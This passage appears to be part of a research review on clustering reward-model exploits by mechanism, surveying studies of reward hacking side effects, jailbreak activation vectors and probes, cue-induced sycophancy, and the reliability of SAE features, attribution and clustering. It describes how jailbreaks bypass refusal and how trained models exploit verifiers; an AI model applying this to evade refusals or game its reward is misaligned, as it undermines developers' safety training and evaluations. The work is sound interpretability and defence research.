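All of these tests use exploits that researchers have already collected, but a model trained against the repaired verifier may find others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the study of five reward models, trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with a penalty for each token in the answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model also stated higher confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither side effect. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown the damage.

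Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere or overcorrects. They constructed four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, so every such score was identical, even if computed with perfect knowledge of the answers' true quality. The cases differed only in the model that would later train against the verifier, and the outcomes ranged from success to failure. They found that none of 30 published works on repairing reward biases reported enough evidence to rule out that the repair had moved the problem elsewhere.

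Even if a group passes all three tests, researchers should attack the repaired verifier again, at least with best-of-N selection and preferably from two different starting models. They can then run the new exploits through the original verifier so that the signatures are comparable with the old ones. If the new exploits fall into the same group, the repair covered only part of the weakness. If they fall into another group, the attacker has probably moved to a different weakness. Some of the new exploits may gain nothing in the original verifier, in which case the repair itself created the error.

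## What similar methods found about jailbreaks and misleading cues

Jailbreaks, which make a language model answer requests it should refuse, raise the same counting problem as exploits. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-turn attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms, and assigns each attack to exactly one mechanism. These seventeen mechanisms need not correspond to seventeen weaknesses inside a model. Researchers have studied this correspondence more directly for jailbreaks than for verifiers. Jailbreaks also allow a convenient matched control, which is the same harmful request without the jailbreak.

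### Two studies from 2024

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They recorded the activation at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer, with and without the jailbreak. For each of the 12 to 14 types that worked reasonably well on a given model, they averaged the difference between the two activations and called the result the type's jailbreak vector.

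On a two-dimensional map, the differences clustered by jailbreak type, but the vectors of different types had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. To test whether this overlap mattered, the researchers took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token. Averaged over all types, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the model and the vector. With a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked. GCG jailbreaks are machine-generated strings with no readable meaning. Subtracting their vector stopped every jailbreak in the three models where the researchers tried it. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests made the models answer 27% to 93% of them, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

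Ball and colleagues considered whether the common mechanism could be that jailbreaks make a request look less harmful to the model. They estimated a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks reduced the activation along this direction, but the size of the reduction did not predict success well. On the Qwen model, one persona-based jailbreak type succeeded 97% of the time with a comparatively small reduction. A possible reason is that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can prevent the refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. Some of the earlier work reviewed in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) found this.

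Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on five newer models. They trained probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On new prompts from known attack types, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

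For the main test, the researchers left each of the ten most successful attack types out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the missing type averaged under 70% in most cases, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit distinct, nonlinear features. Interventions guided by a nonlinear probe also changed the models' behaviour more than those guided by a linear one. In their limitations section, however, they acknowledge that universal features may exist which these probes can't detect.

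### How both results can be right

Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones.

Models mostly refuse the plain requests and answer the successful jailbreaks, so every jailbreak vector is likely to include the difference between refusing and answering. Suppose type A shifts the activation by (1, 1, 0) and type B by (1, 0, 1), where the first entry is a move away from refusal and the other two are specific to each type. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting A's vector from B's shift leaves (0, −1, 1), which removes the move away from refusal, so B fails. This would happen even if entirely different parts of the earlier layers had produced that move in each type. The transfer result is therefore good evidence that the types share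 a late effect, but weak evidence that they share a cause.

A probe can also fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as a misplaced cutoff. Suppose that on known types a probe gives failed attempts a value of −1 and successful ones 1, with the cutoff at 0. If a new type raises every value by 3, failures get 2 and successes get 4. The probe then labels every attempt successful, so its accuracy on a balanced sample is 50%, although it still ranks every success above every failure. Reporting the AUC as well as the accuracy would show that the cutoff is the problem.

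Another reason is that the probe may have learned to recognise attack types. In the study by Kirch and colleagues, depending on the model, the median attack succeeded 2% to 26% of the time and the best attack 14% to over 90% of the time. Recognising the type therefore helps a lot in predicting success, but only for types in the training data. The same problem affects the predictor that Xu and colleagues built for judge errors.

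The choice of models may also explain part of the disagreement. Most of the selected attacks succeeded more than half the time on the older models that Ball and colleagues used. Safety training in newer models may have blocked the easiest common mechanism and left more specialised ones. This would fit the better transfer in the Mistral model, but nobody has tested it directly.

### Traces and attribution graphs

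In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained classifiers on compressed activations from eight models to separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. The two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers, but the researchers warn that a layer where they separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. The prompts also separated in base models, which have had no safety training and so have little trained refusal to overcome. The classifiers may therefore mainly be detecting how jailbreak prompts are written.

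In a second experiment, Kadali and Papalexakis skipped the layers with the strongest signal in a Llama model whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 ordinary prompts normally. However, they counted garbled output as a successful defence, so some of the 78 may reflect damage to the model. They also pooled all the jailbreaks, so the study gives little evidence about whether different types share a mechanism.

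An attribution graph shows which internal features influence one another on a given prompt. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, built such graphs for Llama-2-7B-chat on 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack. They measured rerouting, the average relative change in the strength of the 20 strongest paths through the graph. Rerouting correlated with jailbreak success (0.46), while the number of features the attack suppressed had almost no correlation with it (−0.13). The researchers infer that successful jailbreaks bypass the safety features rather than suppress them.

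The evidence for this is limited because only four attacks succeeded. Three were of one type, context switching, and the correlation among the ten prompts of that type was 0.87. Several other types had no successes to analyse. The harmless prompts were also different requests, not the same requests without the jailbreak, so rerouting partly measures a change of subject. When Wagle and colleagues tried 500 further pairs with unrelated subjects, the two graphs in each pair had so little in common that rerouting was always zero.

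Setting the three strongest new features to zero in each of the four successful attacks didn't restore refusal in any of them. These features made up only about 15% of the new activation, so the new features as a whole could still have been responsible. The paper's abstract describes experiments on several models and interventions that improved robustness, but its results cover only one model and four interventions, all of which failed.

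*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that jailbreaks may work partly by suppressing safety features. A record of only the active features would miss any such suppression.

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation fits all jailbreaks, and look for the smallest explanation of each one. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused:

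1. For every token and every SAE direction, estimate how far restoring the plain request's value would move the model's first output token towards what it was in the refusal.
2. Make the single most useful change.
3. Recompute all the estimates and repeat until the model refuses.

On a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Recomputing after each change probably helps, because a feature's effect can depend on what the method has already restored. In earlier layers, the most useful changes were at the tokens of the request, but in later layers almost all were at punctuation and the formatting tokens that follow the request. A comparison of jailbreaks could therefore give different results at different layers, as with exploits.

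A version of this method for verifiers would compare an exploit with its matched control and choose a few feature changes that cancel most of the gain in score. These changes would serve as the exploit's signature, and their causal effect on the score would already have been tested. But two exploits with the same cause can have different signatures, because the method may pick a different half of a split feature for each. The success of local explanations is therefore not evidence that every jailbreak has its own mechanism.

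### Seven misleading cues in five model families

Misleading cues in question answering resemble what affects an LLM judge more closely than jailbreaks do. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) covers seven such cues in multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. The models come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families.

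The cues' mean-difference directions also worked on datasets left out of the estimate. They separated cases where the model followed the misleading cue from cases where it did not, with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.82 depending on the model, and they beat random directions in all 116 tests. The earlier steering test showed that these directions also affect the answer. The signal was strongest between 55% and 74% of the way through the layers.

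How much the directions overlap depends on the model. On Qwen, four cues formed a tight group: suggested answers, irrelevant facts, wrong worked examples and worked examples with a spurious pattern. The table compares the average cosine similarity within that group with the average for other pairs:

| Model | Within the group of four | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Gemma | 0.32 | 0.24 |
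| Mistral | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| OLMo | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The group was identified from Qwen's results, so the other four models are a fairer test of it. Gemma and Mistral show it weakly, and Llama and OLMo do not show it. Cues that affect behaviour in similar ways also don't reliably have similar directions. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both anchor the model on a particular option, but the cosine between their directions was never above 0.40, and on Llama it was −0.25.

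Steering makes the cues look more closely related than the cosines do. The researchers tried each cue's direction on errors caused by the others, in two models:

| Direction used | Answers restored, Llama | Answers restored, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's, on average | 21.9% | 13.3% |
| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Another cue's direction worked about three quarters as well as the cue's own in both models, even though the directions overlap far more on Qwen than on Llama. Estimation noise lowers the cosines between directions, so the small values for Llama may understate the real overlap. Different directions may also feed into one later step, which would again be a shared late effect. For this experiment, the researchers chose the steering strength that restored the most answers, without requiring that correct answers stay correct, so part of the transfer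 could come from a general push away from whatever the prompt suggests. That can't be the whole explanation, because a direction pooled from the other cues did worse than the cue's own in every case they evaluated.

### What alignment tuning changed

Alignment tuning is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Four of the five base models followed misleading cues on far fewer questions than their tuned versions did, between 0.2% and 3.9% as many. These counts include only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that answers fewer questions correctly also has fewer chances to follow one. OLMo allows a better comparison because its developers released the intermediate stages of training. It followed the cue on 5.3% of the questions it could answer before tuning, and on 57.7% after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning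 on example answers. The directions from that stage had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with those of the final model.

Qwen is the exception. Its base model gave in on about 1.5 times as many questions as the tuned version. The researchers point out that Qwen's developers used tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which might explain the difference, but they couldn't test this.

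The researchers tested whether base models represent the cues without acting on them. They gave these models the same prompts and tried to predict from their activations which questions had misled the tuned model. Some questions are harder even without a cue, so they repeated the prediction with the cue removed. In the four base models other than Qwen's, the cue improved the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.09, and its effect was clearest for suggested answers. The base models' directions also had little in common with those in the tuned models, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10. Tuning therefore seems to have created most of the susceptibility, or at least to have reorganised it heavily.

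Developers often build verifiers from tuned models, so a verifier could inherit some of these directions. But if one stage of training can change them this much, training a reward model on preferences could too. Researchers can use the parent model's directions as candidates, but they have to test them on the verifier itself.

### What carries over to verifiers

The experimental designs apply well to verifier exploits. Researchers can subtract one exploit type's vector from another type's activations, or train a probe without one type and test whether it still predicts which attempts of that type will fool the verifier. The failed attempts kept for comparison serve as the probe's negative cases. Overlap varies from model to model, which fits the advice to regroup exploits for each verifier. The partial transfer between cues resembles what Xu and colleagues found for bias directions in a judge.

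The amount of transfer found between jailbreaks does not carry over to verifier exploits, because a verifier scores answers rather than refusing requests. Refusal is the right response to every harmful request in these tests, so an intervention that pushes too hard towards refusal still counts as a success. A verifier has to give different answers different scores, so an intervention that pushes scores down too hard replaces an undeserved high score with an undeserved low one.

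Subtracting a vector at the input to a linear reward head lowers every score by the same amount, whether or not the exploits are related. In the toy verifier with w = (1, 1), subtracting A's vector, (2, 0), from B's shift, (0, 2), gives (−2, 2), so B's gain falls from 2 to 0. Nulling A's direction instead leaves B's gain at 2. A transfer test on a verifier therefore needs to subtract the vector at an earlier layer and include good answers as a control, since the same subtraction would lower their scores too.

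Refusal may also be more unified than most model behaviors. Developers train models to respond in much the same way to many kinds of harmful request, which could create a single late step that every jailbreak has to get past. An exploit only has to raise a score, which it can do by adding credit for one quality or avoiding a penalty for another. The evaluative axis that Lu and colleagues found might be a similar shared step in LLM judges, but their experiments didn't involve exploits.

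The cue results are a closer match for a judge that picks a verdict, but they come from models that answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In a pilot where the models reasoned first, the directions were much weaker and largely unrelated to the original ones. If judges behave the same way, researchers would have to group exploits separately for the same judge with and without written reasoning.

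## How far the groupings can be trusted

Whether two exploits end up in the same group depends on the SAE, the attribution method, the clustering algorithm and the version of the verifier. Researchers have measured errors in most of these, but mainly in ordinary language models. Their results are a rough guide to how large the errors are in a verifier, and anyone who groups exploits has to repeat the checks on the verifier they are studying.

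### Features that change with the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30% on Llama-3-8B, with 131,000 features per SAE. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight.

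In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement when they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The smaller dictionary, with 16,384 features, probably explains part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

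Longer training reduces the problem, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The design of the SAE makes a larger difference. An SAE that penalises total activity had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, against 89% for the TopK design. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistency, reports a mean correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different TopK runs when the design is suitable.

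Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span nearly the same subspace. The SAEs seem to describe that subspace with different axes, which can change a grouping completely. In the toy verifier with w = (1, 1), exploit A shifts h by (2, 0) and exploit B shifts it by (0, 2). If an SAE has a feature along each axis, the features' contributions to the gain are (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, with a similarity of 0. Suppose a second SAE has features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first feature points the same way as w, so it accounts for the whole gain of both exploits. The contributions are then (2, 0) for both, with a similarity of 1. A raises the activity of the second feature and B lowers it, but that feature doesn't affect the score. As with split features, comparing the rebuilt shifts would show that the exploits differ, because the shifts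 are at right angles with either SAE.

Researchers can check the groupings by training at least three SAEs with different seeds, grouping the exploits with each, and measuring how well the groupings agree. They can also report how much of each exploit's gain comes from features that reappear in the other SAEs.

### SAE features against plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE-based probes add anything to ordinary probes on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of several ordinary probes, then picked again with SAE-based probes among the candidates. Including the SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC on new data when training data was plentiful, and did not raise it when data was scarce or classes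 were unbalanced. SAE probes also had no advantage over logistic regression when the researchers corrupted the labels or changed the kind of text.

A grouping can be wrong if it relies on a feature that is narrower than it looks. A feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations. A feature for false citations could likewise respond to only one citation format, so exploits that used another format would seem to belong to a different group.

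The comparison also depends on the strength of the ordinary probes. SAE probes that combined information from all tokens won on 19.6% of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues tested, but on only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could do the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) agree that the choice of baseline matters, but caution that it can't explain every conflict between studies, because the models, data and classifiers differed too.

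Newer SAEs have not clearly changed the result. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) did better than its rivals on one standard benchmark but only marginally better on the 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Plain probes detected these features with a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, although the probes were trained on labelled examples.

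*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose features had to stay random or close to random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. In a separate test on artificial data, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, but still explained 71% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs its input well may therefore have no feature for a rare family of exploits.

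If researchers can already label a cue, a plain probe is the better default. SAEs may still help with exploits that nobody has labelled, but the classification tasks do not test this. Researchers can check by clustering the same exploits by SAE contributions, by raw activation differences, and by the features of a partly random SAE. If the trained SAE's groups do no better than the others in nulling tests, the SAE has added nothing to the grouping.

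### Attribution that disagrees with measured effects

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested attribution patching on five tiny transformers fully trained on a bracket-matching task. For each part of a model, McCann estimated how replacing the part's activation with its average value would change the model's error, then made the replacement and measured the change. The estimates correlated negatively with the measurements in three of the five models (−0.63, −0.22 and −0.19) and positively in the other two (0.11 and 0.59). On Pythia-70M, a larger model, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

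The Pythia result covers only six blocks, so it is weak evidence of how often attribution fails in general. Integrated gradients reached 0.98 on the same blocks, but they equal the measured effect by construction, apart from numerical error, so this is not independent evidence in their favour. McCann's explanation is that training had brought the error close to a minimum, where gradients are small and noisy. Training does not minimise a verifier's score, so this cause may matter less for exploits than saturation does.

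Attribution works well in some models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that it had a correlation of 0.95 with activation patching in one robot-control model but no significant correlation in the other. Researchers checking this agreement on their own verifier should check each candidate group separately, because a high overall correlation can hide a small family of exploits for which the estimates are wrong.

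If the agreement is poor, two alternatives still take less compute than patching everything. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules. It reports closer agreement with activation patching. Zhang and Wang instead make a few exact measurements and use them to learn how to correct the remaining estimates.

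Even accurate attributions depend on the examples used. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the parts of the model identified as important changed when they drew new examples of the same task or rephrased the prompts. A better estimation method reduced the variation between samples. The variation from rephrasing is harder to remove because, according to Wu and colleagues, differently worded prompts actually use different parts of the model. Two exploits of the same weakness could therefore have different signatures just because they are worded differently. To check for this, researchers can rephrase a sample of exploits, confirm that they still work, and see how many stay in their group. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that studies of this kind seldom report such uncertainty.

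### Directions at right angles can still interact

Two groups whose directions are at right angles do not always reflect two separate weaknesses. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) took the mean-difference direction for refusal and used gradient descent to find another refusal direction at right angles to it. Nulling either direction made the other weaker in later layers.

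Nulling a direction in one layer changes the input to every later layer. Suppose an early layer of a verifier represents "contains a citation" along direction r, and a later MLP adds "somebody credible approves" along direction v whenever r is present. Even if r and v are at right angles, nulling r also removes v, because they are two stages of one process.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if nulling either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged in every layer examined. They found several refusal directions that nearly met this criterion. In Gemma-2-2B, nulling more of them at once made the model answer more harmful requests, which suggests that the directions do not all act through one mechanism. However, the researchers fitted all the directions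 to produce the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

The same test works for groups of exploits. Researchers null one group's direction in an early layer, measure how strongly the other group's direction appears afterwards, and then repeat the test with the groups swapped. In the citation example, nulling r removes v, but nulling v leaves r unchanged in the earlier layers, so the r stage comes before the v stage.

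An intervention can also work through a route that the verifier never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a published case, and a small example illustrates the problem. Let w = (0, 1, 1), and suppose an exploit shifts h from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 2). The first entry detects the cue but does not affect the score, and the second is always zero in real text, so the whole gain of 2 points comes from the third. If researchers copy the exploit's component along (1, 1, 0) into the control, the control becomes (1, 1, 0) and its score rises by 1 point. The direction seems to explain half the gain, but the increase comes from the second entry, which the exploit never changed. Comparing the edited activations with those of real exploits can reveal such cases.

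### Groups in noise

Shuffling the contributions is one way to produce null data, which lacks the structure researchers hope to find. Another is to write two neutral versions of each control and subtract one version's activations from the other's. These differences contain the effects of rewriting but no exploit. If the full procedure finds groups in them as compact as the exploit groups, the exploit groups may also come from rewriting.

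Resampling tests whether the groups depend on a few particular exploits. Researchers can repeatedly draw 80% of the exploits, cluster them again, and compare each result with the original grouping of the same exploits. The group numbers are arbitrary, so the comparison has to use pairs of exploits. The Rand index is the share of pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart.

One run might group six exploits as {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another as {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Of the 15 pairs, both runs put two together (1 with 2, and 5 with 6) and keep five apart, so the Rand index is 7/15, or 0.47. Random groupings of the same sizes would average 0.52, so 0.47 is slightly below chance, even though it may look like moderate agreement.

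The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that both groupings put in the same group, and E is the number expected by chance. M is the number of pairs that share a group in one grouping, averaged over the two groupings. Here each grouping has six such pairs out of 15, so M = 6, E = 6 × 6/15 = 2.4 and T = 2. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 is the level expected by chance. The index here is (T − E)/(M − E) = −0.4/3.6 = −0.11, so the two runs agree no better than chance.

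The correction matters even more with many groups. If two unrelated runs each divide 100 exploits into ten groups of ten, the plain Rand index averages 0.83, because most pairs of exploits are in different groups in both runs. The adjusted index corrects for this chance agreement and averages 0.

The adjusted index can be high even when a small group is lost. Suppose one run finds groups of 50, 45 and 5 exploits, and another merges the 5 with the 45. The index is 0.91 even though the smallest group has disappeared, so it is worth also reporting how often each group reappears on its own.

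Stable groups are not necessarily real. If the signatures form one long cloud without a gap, K-means with K = 2 may still cut it near the middle every time. Groups that only reflect answer length can be just as stable.

### Labels that sound right

In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.99. A language model that saw examples of the feature's activity labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who grouped exploits by that label could easily mistake the feature for a response to academic authority.

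In other cases the label is accurate but the feature appears in only some training runs. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature was active, yet the other SAE had no similar feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Labels could still score highly, although few features reappeared across seeds. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that the verifier uses the feature.

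A feature may also separate two sets of text for a trivial reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. If exploits and controls differ in such details, a group could reflect only formatting and still be given a name that sounds like a real type of exploit.

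Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples that activate the feature. The evidence is better if the label can be used to predict the feature's activity on unseen texts, including texts that fit the label only superficially. Researchers can test the label for a group of exploits in a similar way, by giving it to people or models who have not seen the grouping and asking them to pick out the group's members from a mixture of new exploits.

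### When the verifier changes

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning, and preference training. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The most important components also differed between methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, and an MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect after fine-tuning with reasoning. After preference training, the effect was spread over several MLPs. Retraining a verifier could similarly move a weakness to other components without removing it.

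An SAE trained on an earlier checkpoint may also become less accurate as the model changes. McCann found that an SAE trained on one model reconstructed the activations of a second model, trained from a different seed, less accurately than predicting their average would. Rotating the second model's activations to match the first's restored nearly all of the accuracy. McCann reports that rotations also account for differences between checkpoints of a single training run. None of these models had more than 70 million parameters.

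After retraining a verifier, researchers can regroup the exploits that still work and compare the old and new groupings with the adjusted Rand index. Attackers can also weaken internal measurements by optimising against them, so a grouping needs new checks even when the verifier stays the same.

### What to report

Other researchers can check a grouping if its authors state:

- the exact version of the verifier, its prompt, and whether it writes out its reasoning;
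- how they collected the exploits and controls, which reference for quality they used, and how many attempts failed, since selecting only successes can create false groups;
- the layer, tokens and scaling behind each signature, and the estimator, because different estimators can give different directions for the same exploit;
- for SAEs, the design, training text and number of seeds, and how much of the gain lies in the reconstruction error;
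- the agreement between attribution and patching for each group;
- the clustering algorithm, how they chose the number of groups, the adjusted Rand index across samples and seeds, and the result on null data;
- who or what wrote the labels, and how well they predict new cases;
- every intervention they tried, including those that failed, with its effect on exploits outside the group and on good answers. If they used a probe, they should give its AUC on exploit types left out of training.
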